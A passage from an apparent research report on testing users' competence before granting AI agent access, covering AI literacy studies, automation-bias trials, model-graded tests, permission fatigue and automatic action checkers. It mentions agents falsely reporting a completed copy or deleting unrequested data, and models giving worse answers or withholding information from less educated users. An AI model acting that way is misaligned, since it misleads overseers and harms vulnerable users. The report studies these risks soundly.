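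The pass mark also affects whether the gate is worth having. If the correlation stays at 0.2 but only the lowest-scoring 5% fail, the gate stops about 52 harmful users and blocks 448 safe ones, or 8.6 for each harmful user stopped. If letting in one harmful user is ten times as bad as blocking one safe user, this lenient gate is worth having but the stricter one isn't.

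## Checking whether people who understand AI use it more safely

Studies of drivers and hospital staff are only indirect evidence of how well a test for AI users would predict their conduct. Researchers have begun to collect more direct evidence, much of it on "AI literacy", a loose term for knowing how AI works, using it competently and judging its output. A bank that wanted a ready-made quiz for people using its payments agent would probably start with an AI literacy test, but many of these tests don't measure knowledge.

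### Self-ratings and tests with right answers

Most older measures of AI literacy are questionnaires in which people rate themselves. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a self-rating questionnaire and a test with right answers. On the questionnaire, teachers rated statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks" from 1 to 5. In one of the test's 25 multiple-choice questions, they had to pick the task that called for a high "temperature", the chatbot setting that controls how varied its answers are. The right answer was brainstorming new character designs for a video game. A teacher could strongly agree with the statement without knowing how to answer the question.

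The two kinds of measure barely agree. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of such instruments, reports that the teachers' self-ratings and test results correlated at between 0.07 and 0.24, depending on which topics one compares. Verí also pooled three studies of German-speaking adults, with 2,765 participants in all, and found an average correlation of only 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). If self-ratings and scores both follow bell curves with a correlation of $r$, the chance that someone with an above-average self-rating also has an above-average score is:

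$$P(\text{high score} \mid \text{high self-rating}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.055 gives 52%, hardly better than a coin toss, and even 0.24 gives only 58%.

The pooled figure isn't very reliable. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same questionnaire. The largest carries 77% of the weight, and its published correlation and p-value are inconsistent with each other. But Zhang and colleagues also found weak agreement, with a different questionnaire in a different country, so a provider shouldn't decide whom to admit by asking people whether they understand AI. Research findings about "people with high AI literacy" may also be about people who rate their own literacy highly, since 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales in a 2024 review by Lintner, cited by Verí, were self-ratings.

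Tests with right answers do better than self-ratings. One such test correlated at 0.58 with another of the same kind. Among 83 people, scores on a 20-question test called GLAT predicted performance on tasks done with a chatbot better than self-ratings did. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), which grew out of a US Navy robotics training programme, compared a general knowledge test with questions about realistic work scenarios. The scenario questions better predicted how people did on practical tasks in a competition, but the general test better predicted how well they explained their choices in their own words.

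One partial exception is the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, a questionnaire of 13 statements about matters such as whether people verify what AI tells them. According to Verí, people with higher scores were more accurate at judging claims in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. The scale may predict accuracy because it concerns habits rather than knowledge. It would probably stop doing so if it were used to decide who gets access, since anyone who wanted access could agree that they always check.

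None of this covers agents well. Verí found no validated test of the full range of skills needed to supervise one, such as granting the smallest permission a task needs, noticing when new information makes an approved plan unsafe, and checking independently that the agent did what it reports. The bank could use an existing test to find out whether its customer knows what a language model is, but not whether she would limit the agent to companies she has paid before. Letting candidates work with an AI during the test doesn't automatically solve this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that the AI alone does well on many of the tasks researchers use, so a good result on those tasks is weak evidence of the person's skill.

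### People who know less are often keener on AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports six studies that used tests with right answers and a seventh that compared countries. The studies mostly found that people who know more about AI want to use it less. In four polls conducted beforehand, about two-thirds or more of respondents had predicted the opposite. The table gives correlations for five of the studies, calculated from the published statistics.

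| Participants | What they wanted or did | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreed with favourable statements about AI products | −0.60 |
| 234 American students | Would use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Reported using AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 American adults | Preferred an AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
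| 1,000 online participants | Were interested in AI products | −0.07 |

The country figure is the least useful here, because it measures knowledge by indicators such as job titles and online courses, and countries differ in many other ways. Students with ten more correct answers out of 25 scored, on average, about half a point lower on a five-point scale that ran from not using the chatbot to handing in its text unchanged.

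Tully and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people who knew less about AI were more likely to find it magical and feel awe at it, even though they also thought it less capable and feared it more. The pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotion or humour. A payments agent mostly handles figures, so customers who know more about AI might be keener to use one. A companion chatbot that seems affectionate might appeal most to people who know least about how it works.

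The studies didn't measure accidents, and people who want to use AI won't necessarily use it unsafely. A student who hands in a chatbot's poem, for example, may break the university's rules without coming to any harm. The studies do suggest that a company that turned away low scorers could lose some of its most enthusiastic customers. Tully and colleagues advise marketers to consider targeting this group.

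### Confidence in AI-assisted work

A user who overrates the work she does with AI has little reason to check it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from a law school entrance exam with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13.0 right but believed they had got 16.5. Those who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21. In a second experiment, with 245 ChatGPT users, the correlation was 0.20.

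HIIT, a Finnish research institute, publicised the result in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested there that AI literacy "might be very technical" and so does little to help people work with AI. That is plausible, since someone can know how engineers train a language model without knowing which of its 20 answers are wrong.

But this finding is not a good reason to think that learning about AI makes people worse judges of their work. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the differences between people, and the participants rated their own understanding. Someone who exaggerates how much she knows about AI may well exaggerate her exam score too, whatever she really knows. The study does give another reason not to use self-ratings to decide who gets access.

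The second experiment also casts doubt on whether ChatGPT caused the overconfidence. The 207 people who worked without it got 9.7 right on average and thought they had got 13.6, about the same overestimate as people who used it. Trusting ChatGPT wasn't a bad policy in this case either. It averaged 13.65 on its own in the first experiment, so a participant who accepted every answer would have done slightly better than the typical participant. Accepting an AI's answer without checking is dangerous when it contains a serious mistake that the user could have caught.

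### Trained doctors who received flawed advice

The clearest test of whether trained users catch an AI's mistakes comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical references. The researchers showed half of the doctors error-free recommendations and deliberately inserted errors into three of the six cases for the other half.

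Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in marked the reasoning. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

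So 20 hours of training, far more than the universities' half-hour courses, did not fully protect these doctors from automation bias. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done much worse. There was also no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from believing bad advice.

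Expertise in the subject gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The bank customer is in a similar position after forty harmless payments, but has much less training in spotting a harmful one.

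A lesson that simply made people distrust AI would create a different problem, because they would also reject good advice. Researchers therefore often measure two rates:

$$R_{\text{accept}} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, then accepted correct advice}}{\text{wrong at first and received correct advice}}$$

$$R_{\text{resist}} = \frac{\text{right at first, then resisted wrong advice}}{\text{right at first and received wrong advice}}$$

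Somebody who ignores every suggestion scores 100% on resisting wrong advice and zero on accepting correct advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised 46 doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When its advice came with a citation that supported it, the doctors accepted 77% of the correct advice they needed, compared with 34% otherwise. But they resisted only 35% of the wrong advice when it had a supporting citation, compared with 92% otherwise. Courses often tell users to check an AI's sources. These doctors had looked at the sources and judged whether they supported the answer, yet they usually followed wrong advice that had a supporting source. The researchers didn't assign citations at random, so the answers with supporting sources may have been more persuasive in other ways.

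The total harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it makes an error with probability $e$, and the user accepts an error with probability $a$, the chance of harm in any one decision is:

$$P(\text{harm}) = e \times a$$

Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of the payments it proposes and the customer approves 80% of those, so 1.6% of proposed payments go through with errors. A lesson that cut her approval of bad payments to 60% would reduce this to 1.2%. An agent that made half as many errors would reduce it to 0.8% without a lesson, as long as she didn't check less carefully as a result.

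Two pathology studies suggest how widely the harm from wrong AI advice can vary. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), while correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of a more accurate system. Of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, 477 changed from wrong to right, and only 12 (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

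### Training and cues that changed behaviour

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a second trial by the Pakistani researchers, tested a remedy. The 72 participants, all AI-trained doctors, were randomly divided into two groups. Both groups saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the advice's likely accuracy. The ratings were averages from three other language models. According to the trial's abstract, this group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

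The cue is far more specific than the 20-hour course. A doctor who has learned that language models make mistakes still has to work out which of the six recommendations is wrong, whereas a red light shows her where to look. She also doesn't have to rely on recalling the risk in time. But the trial doesn't show which part of the cue helped. It may also overstate the benefit, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has planted more easily than one that language models tend to share, and the light would be green if all the models made the same mistake.

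General lessons can change behaviour too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy workshop improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Their self-ratings hardly changed and didn't predict how they behaved or how well they did, so a university that judged the workshop by a questionnaire would have missed most of its benefit. The workshop was more specific than a course on how AI works, since it taught students to question the model's answers.

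*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people. Feedback that drew attention to their own thinking reduced how much of the work they handed over to an AI assistant, but did not make them significantly better at predicting their scores on a final test. Participants in every group underestimated their scores, by roughly half a question to one question out of six, so overconfidence is not universal.

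Some failures have little to do with ignorance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. Making corrections easier might therefore help as much as explaining why they matter. If the customer can reject a payment with one tap but has to fill in a form to query one, she will probably query very few.

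*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they also receive AI literacy training. But a bigger benefit from good advice wouldn't show that trained doctors resist bad advice. To test that, researchers would have to train some doctors and not others, then show both groups the same flawed recommendations. Making the training specific doesn't guarantee that it works either, as shown by UC San Diego Health's phishing lessons about the exact email an employee had just clicked on.

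### Understanding the AI but not its work

A user may know how AI systems fail and still not understand what one has just done for her. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this with 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. None of them knew Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

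The programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the rest, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. Anthropic, where the research took place, reported that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which programmers need to do to catch an AI's mistakes. All the participants already had some familiarity with AI coding tools, so knowing the tools did not prevent the lower scores.

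How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
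| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix and check their code | 4 | 24% |

The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the curious programmers may have learned more whichever approach they used. The quiz came right after the task, and the instructions encouraged everyone to work fast. Still, the first and fourth groups both let the AI write the code, and the main difference Anthropic noticed was that the first group then checked whether they understood it.

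Other experiments also suggest that the effect of AI on learning depends on how people use it, but they differ on whether the overall effect is positive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later supervised test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The same paper describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

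Easy access to AI can encourage people to rely on it in less useful ways. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. People who struggle may ask for more help, which would explain part of the difference.

These results give some support to Velinov's view that students should learn to work without AI first, since programmers who did the work themselves were better at finding errors afterwards. But the quiz didn't test how well anyone supervised an AI, so it is still an assumption that the same programmers would catch more of its mistakes. A comprehension gate has a timing problem, because the bank can test its customer on how agents work before she gets access but can't yet ask her about a payment the agent will propose in March. A question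 when the agent proposes the payment, such as who will receive the money and what it is for, would test whether she understands the work.

### The evidence for each harm

The studies cover some of the harms a gate might address much better than others.

| Harm | Evidence that knowledge or training helps | Evidence that it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Relying too much on AI | A workshop improved how students used a language model | Flawed advice misled doctors with 20 hours of training |
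| Misjudging one's own AI-assisted work | None in these studies | Feedback reduced reliance but didn't improve self-assessment |
| Not understanding what the AI produced | People who asked for explanations scored higher, but they chose to ask | Programmers familiar with AI tools still learned less |
| Emotional dependence | Not measured | People attribute feelings to chatbots they know are machines |
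| Disclosing private data | Not measured | Knowing it is a machine can make socially anxious people disclose more |
| Approving an agent's actions carelessly | Not measured | Practitioners say their attention depends on trust, time and energy |

There is reasonable evidence that teaching people about AI helps with only one harm in the table, over-reliance. Even there, the strongest result, from the second doctors' trial, came from a cue about each case. The evidence on emotional dependence and private data comes from Frei and Sparzynski's work on companion chatbots and concerns one fact, that the chatbot isn't human. A lesson about a specific danger, such as what happens to a Social Security number after a user pastes it into a chat, might do better. The evidence on approvals comes from interviews and a survey, so it can't show what a lesson would change.

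None of these studies made access to an AI system depend on passing a test. Verí proposes a set of workplace tests with separate requirements for knowledge, checking claims and controlling an agent in a realistic task, but they are meant for deciding which training employees need or can skip. No study in the review, which searched for work up to August 2026, had tried the proposed set of tests or its pass marks. Verí says researchers would need to examine how often the tests wrongly pass or fail people before anyone bases important decisions on them.

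Careless approval would be practical to study first, because researchers can test for it safely. They could send every participant's agent a fake invoice and record who approves it, which would give them far more cases to study than real fraud would. If 30% of untrained users approved the invoice and a lesson cut this to 25%, a trial would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

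## Having the model write, ask and mark the test

If a bank makes customers explain a payment before it goes through, someone has to write the questions and judge the answers within seconds, at any hour. A language model can do both. Unlike a fixed quiz, it can ask about the task at hand and discuss customers' mistakes with them. But it can also write misleading questions or mark down good answers.

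### A database migration, from request to decision

Suppose a small travel company keeps its bookings in a database on an ageing server. The office manager wants an agent to copy everything to a cloud service and then delete the old database. Her boss has approved this, so she would pass a check of her identity and purpose.

The examination starts from the permissions the agent needs, which are to read the old database, write to the new one and delete the old one. Ordinary software can match these to a list of hazards that database specialists have written in advance:

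- The copy may be incomplete even though the agent reports success.
- The only backup may be on the server that the agent is about to clear.
- Bookings that arrive during the copying may never reach the new database.
- The agent may delete something nobody asked it to delete.

The model then uses details of her company to write scenarios that cover these hazards, and asks her to answer in her own words. The specialists have also written a rubric, which lists three points that a good answer to each question should contain, one of them essential.

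| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent reports that it has copied all 48,210 bookings and asks to delete the old database. What do you do before you reply? | Checks the copy without relying on the agent's report (essential); has a tested backup that the agent can't delete; keeps the old database for a while |
| The old server runs out of space during the copying, and the agent proposes to delete a large folder called "archive_old". Customers are still making bookings. What do you do? | Refuses until a person has looked in the folder (essential); stops the agent by removing its access; makes sure the new bookings get copied too |

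The office manager replies to the first question, "In line with best practice, I would ask the agent to confirm that it has validated the data and that backups are in place. I would then authorise the deletion." She replies to the second, "I would instruct it to remove only files we no longer require, so that we stay on schedule."

A technician at the same company, who is still learning English, takes the same test. His first answer is "not delete yet. i count bookings in both and open some old ones. make backup where agent can not reach, try restore it. keep old database 2 weeks." His second answer is "no. i take away agent access so it stops. maybe backup is in this folder, i look. after, copy also new bookings."

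The office manager's first answer mentions validation and backups, but she would take the agent's word for both. People often leave out what seems obvious to them, so before marking the answer the model asks, "How would you know that the agent's confirmation was right?" This follow-up mustn't suggest the answer, as "Would you count the bookings yourself?" would. She would earn the essential point by saying that she would compare the two databases herself, but she says she would ask the agent to check again, so she gets no points. She gets none for her second answer either, because she would let the agent decide which files the company needs. The technician gets all six points.

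For each point, the model records yes or no and the words it based the mark on, so that a person can review a disputed mark. It then explains to the office manager that an agent can report success after a failed copy, and that a backup on the old server is lost along with the server. It tests her again with a new scenario, perhaps about moving an email archive.

The final decision should follow a fixed rule, because a model's overall impression would be hard to predict or appeal against. The rule might require two of the three points on each question, including the essential one. The technician would then get permission to delete this one database, and that permission would expire when the job was done. If the office manager failed again, the agent could still do the copying for her, but it would have to wait for a qualified colleague to approve the deletion.

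### Questions nobody has tried before

Test designers normally send each question to experts for review, then try it on a representative group. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) explains that the trial can show how difficult a question is, whether it separates strong candidates from weak ones, and whether it unfairly disadvantages some groups. A question the model has just written has had neither the review nor the trial.

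Most evidence on the quality of model-written questions concerns multiple choice. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) compared Portuguese questions written by people and by models, and found them generally comparable in difficulty and how well they separated stronger from weaker students. Students chose the human writers' wrong options more often, which suggests that the models' wrong options were less believable. Free-text questions have no options, so they avoid this weakness.

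Factual errors are a more serious risk. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 summarized consent forms for cancer trials and wrote questions to check patients' understanding. The questions agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time, but GPT-4 made errors when it went beyond the source text. In the database test, the model can safely invent the number of bookings, but if it invented a rule that the cloud service restores deleted data for 30 days, it could cause the accident that the test was meant to prevent. The model should therefore take its facts from the specialists' list.

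Models can't yet play the candidates well enough to try out new questions, though using them would be quick. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models and found none reliable enough to replace people in a pilot. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared answers about computer skills, and its results suggest that one reason is that simulated people rarely report low skills. Real people chose the lowest skill category in 21% of their answers, compared with 0.2% for simulated people. About 14% of the real people put themselves in the lowest category for every skill, and none of the simulated ones did. A simulated trial could therefore fail to show that a question confuses beginners.

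As a compromise, specialists could write a few dozen scenarios and test them on people. The model would then change only details such as the type of company, the size of the database and the name of the folder. The questions would be less fresh, but the designers would know roughly how hard they were.

### How closely models agree with human markers

Researchers usually compare markers with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. It corrects for agreement by chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

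$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of answers to which the model gave mark $i$ and the person gave mark $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) points out that an ordinary correlation can be misleading. If a model always gave one mark fewer than a teacher, the correlation would be perfect, but everyone the teacher had only just passed would fail.

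The closest evidence to the database example comes from *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), which covers 1,200 exam answers about operating a computer through typed commands. The best model's agreement with the human markers, measured by kappa, was 0.886, compared with 0.948 between the markers themselves. A structured rubric improved every model's agreement with the markers, and agreement was highest on the simplest kind of question.

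The results for essays can be far worse. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), models agreed with human markers of university essays no better than chance, with kappas from −0.04 to 0.02. The models also agreed very little with one another about whether an essay's ideas were feasible or relevant. These judgements depend more on the marker's taste than deciding whether somebody refused to delete a folder, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, though they also used different models and different students.

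Even accurate marking can produce many wrong decisions if the rule is strict. Suppose the model recognises each point in a good answer 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. If candidates needed any two of the three points on each question, someone who deserved full marks would fail the two-question test 1.4% of the time. Making one point on each question essential raises this to:

$$1 - \left[0.95 \times (1 - 0.05^2)\right]^2 \approx 10\%$$

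Nearly all of these failures happen because the model misses an essential point, so a second model or a person should check the answer whenever a missing essential point would decide the result.

### Good answers in poor English

The office manager writes better English than the technician, but she would lose the bookings. A marking model that gave higher marks for polished writing could give her access and deny it to him.

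*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for this directly. The researchers rewrote answers in three subjects with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing, keeping the content equally correct. On essay tasks, both models they tested gave the rewritten answers lower marks, by between 0.64 and 4.25 standard deviations, despite instructions not to penalise style. The rewriting had little effect on marks in mathematics and programming. The technician's answers are prose about a technical subject, so it is hard to say which result would apply to him.

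The language of an answer can also affect its mark. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), models marked the same content in different languages on a five-point scale, and average marks differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest marks, while French, Italian and Spanish got some of the lowest. Letting people answer in their own language is sensible, but the same answer, if it is near the pass mark, might then pass in Hindi and fail in French.

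Models sometimes mark non-native writers more leniently than human markers do. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a study by Liu, Qi and Lu that found this in 880 English essays by native speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. All four groups benefited, especially the German speakers. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that scoring errors for non-native writers increased when the model correctly identified them as non-native, although the pattern varied between essay topics. Hiding a candidate's name and profile from the marking model might help a little, but the wording of an answer can still reveal where its writer comes from.

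Telling a model to ignore style doesn't reliably work, so a provider should measure how much style affects the marks before launch. It could collect a few hundred answers, rewrite each in several styles without changing the content, and compare the marks. If the technician's answer earned six points in fluent English and four in his own wording, the provider would know that the test was partly measuring fluency in English.

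### Models that explain consent forms

Medical researchers have tried models in a similar teaching role. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues on consent to coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. One group went through the usual consent process with a doctor, and the other asked GPT-3 questions about the procedure. The GPT-3 group understood the risks significantly better, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so a newer model might well do better. The trial measured what patients knew, but their questions didn't affect whether they could have the procedure.

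The same review describes a simulated consultation in which people spent 15 to 20 minutes asking GPT-4 about an operation. Afterwards, 71% felt well enough informed to decide, but only 57% felt respected and would recommend the process. Feeling informed is weak evidence of understanding, as Emanuel and colleagues' trial of consent forms showed.

*RESPECT*, which describes a conversational consent system, suggests that a machine could help people who defer to authority or want to seem like model participants. The office manager may find it easier to tell a program than a colleague that she doesn't know what a backup is. But she has less reason to admit it if the program will decide whether she gets access. The provider could separate the lesson from the test and promise that nothing she asks during the lesson will count against her.

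### One test at sign-up, or a question before each dangerous action

The office manager could take a general test when she opens her account, or answer a short question whenever her agent is about to do something dangerous.

| | Test at sign-up | Question before a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How agents fail in general | This database and this deletion |
| Timing | Possibly months earlier | Seconds earlier |
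| Trying it out beforehand | Straightforward | Possible only for the basic scenarios |
| Main weakness | She may have forgotten | She may be in a hurry or answer by habit |

The question just before the action reminds her of the risk, but repetition can weaken the reminder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best published figures on this, from a coding agent that used to ask permission for individual actions by default. Users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so approving them wasn't necessarily careless. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although they may also have rejected some because they disliked the approach.

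Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own company's data might do better, but this less easily explains why testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

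With repetition, people start approving requests automatically because approval is nearly always the right answer. If a programmer sees 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, she will see a dangerous one about once every 20 working days. Each approval lets her continue working immediately, while reading a request carefully almost never brings a visible benefit. The requests also look alike, so she learns to respond when the box appears, before reading the command inside it. If she approves something harmful, she may not find out until much later, or may never connect the damage with her approval.

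Many users then turn off the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Users would probably treat frequent comprehension questions the same way, and a free-text answer takes longer than a click.

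Anthropic responded by having a second AI system check each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study and performed no worse as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused. Anthropic sells the product and wants agents to work for longer without interruption, so an independent replication would be useful. In a separate analysis of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatically checked ones, but users in the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

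Automatic checks could make comprehension questions rare enough that people keep paying attention to them. The agent would copy the bookings without interruption, and the office manager would answer a question only when the checker flagged an action such as deleting the old database. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the system, the checker has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. If each block led to a question, about nine sessions in ten would have none. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and deleting a company's bookings is such a change.

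A provider could use both kinds of test. A short test at sign-up would teach the user general facts, such as that an agent can report success when it has failed, while she has time to learn them. The later question would check whether she can apply them to her own database.

### Judging expertise from the conversation

A provider could also skip the test and let the model estimate what the user knows from how she writes. Someone who asks about "point-in-time recovery" and "foreign keys" probably has more experience with databases than someone who asks the agent to "move our stuff to the cloud". The model could then give the first user more freedom without interrupting her.

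In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues investigated whether a model forms such estimates internally. They took thousands of artificial conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, level of education or economic status, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify these attributes from the numbers inside Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B as it processed the text. The most accurate probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, and 96% of the time for education.

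*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) casts doubt on what those figures show. A classifier trained on the words and letter patterns in the same conversations, without using a language model, identified the user's education with 97% accuracy and did about as well as the probes on the other attributes. The probes could therefore have been picking up only wording that reveals the user's background. The model may still have an internal representation of the user, but testing for one would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal these attributes.

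For access decisions, the bigger problem is that education isn't the same as understanding an agent. A historian with a doctorate may not know that a backup can fail, while a technician who left school at 16 restores one every month. Chen and colleagues' probes sorted people by whether they had some schooling, a high-school education or a college education, which would wrongly rank the historian above the technician. Real people also reveal less about themselves than characters written to represent a particular group.

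There is already evidence that models treat people worse because of such cues. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2024) tested several models with descriptions of users who varied in education and English fluency. All the models gave worse answers to some of the less educated or less fluent users, and the gap was largest for people who were both. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the finding shows how an inferred gate could work without anyone designing it. The technician would get a vaguer answer or a refusal, and he would have no score to dispute and might not know that the model had judged him.

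Users can also claim to be experts. Suppose 100 people want an agent to delete a database, and 30 of them are experienced. If 24 of those 30 mention their experience and 4 of the other 70 falsely claim it, 86% of the claims are true. Once people learn that the claim unlocks deletion, perhaps 35 of the 70 inexperienced people will make it, and only 41% of the claims will be true. Faking expertise is much harder when the user has to answer two questions about backups, at least without another AI's help.

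### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on what users claim

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, a model should distinguish what the user has said from what it has inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. One example in the rules is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. By the same reasoning, a model that guesses from the office manager's vocabulary that she is a database expert should state that assumption or ask her before it deletes the bookings.

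The rules also discourage a model from overruling users because it thinks it knows better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help her to reflect, but she makes the decision. Mowshowitz also notes that users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects. The office manager could therefore tell the agent to be less cautious without any check that she understands what she is giving up.

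Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) deals more directly with unverified claims. Because Claude usually can't confirm who it is talking to, the document suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across the whole group. Good evidence that a user is a doctor, for instance, can justify answering a question about maximum doses more freely, but Claude should bear in mind that some people pose as professionals to get round its safeguards. A claim of expertise therefore carries some weight, but less as the possible harm grows.

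This approach suits requests for information, where the main worry is often what a stranger might do with the answer. It is less suited to the office manager, who is honest about her job but mistaken about backups. Her employer can protect the bookings more simply by instructing the agent that only the technician may approve deletions. KIberblick explains that, under OpenAI's rules, preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

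## Making sure the person who passed is the person using the system

A rule that only the technician may approve deletions works only if the approval really comes from him. The office manager could use his login, or he could have passed the test with another AI's help. He might also have passed it two years ago, when the agent worked differently. Even a well-written test can fail in several ways:

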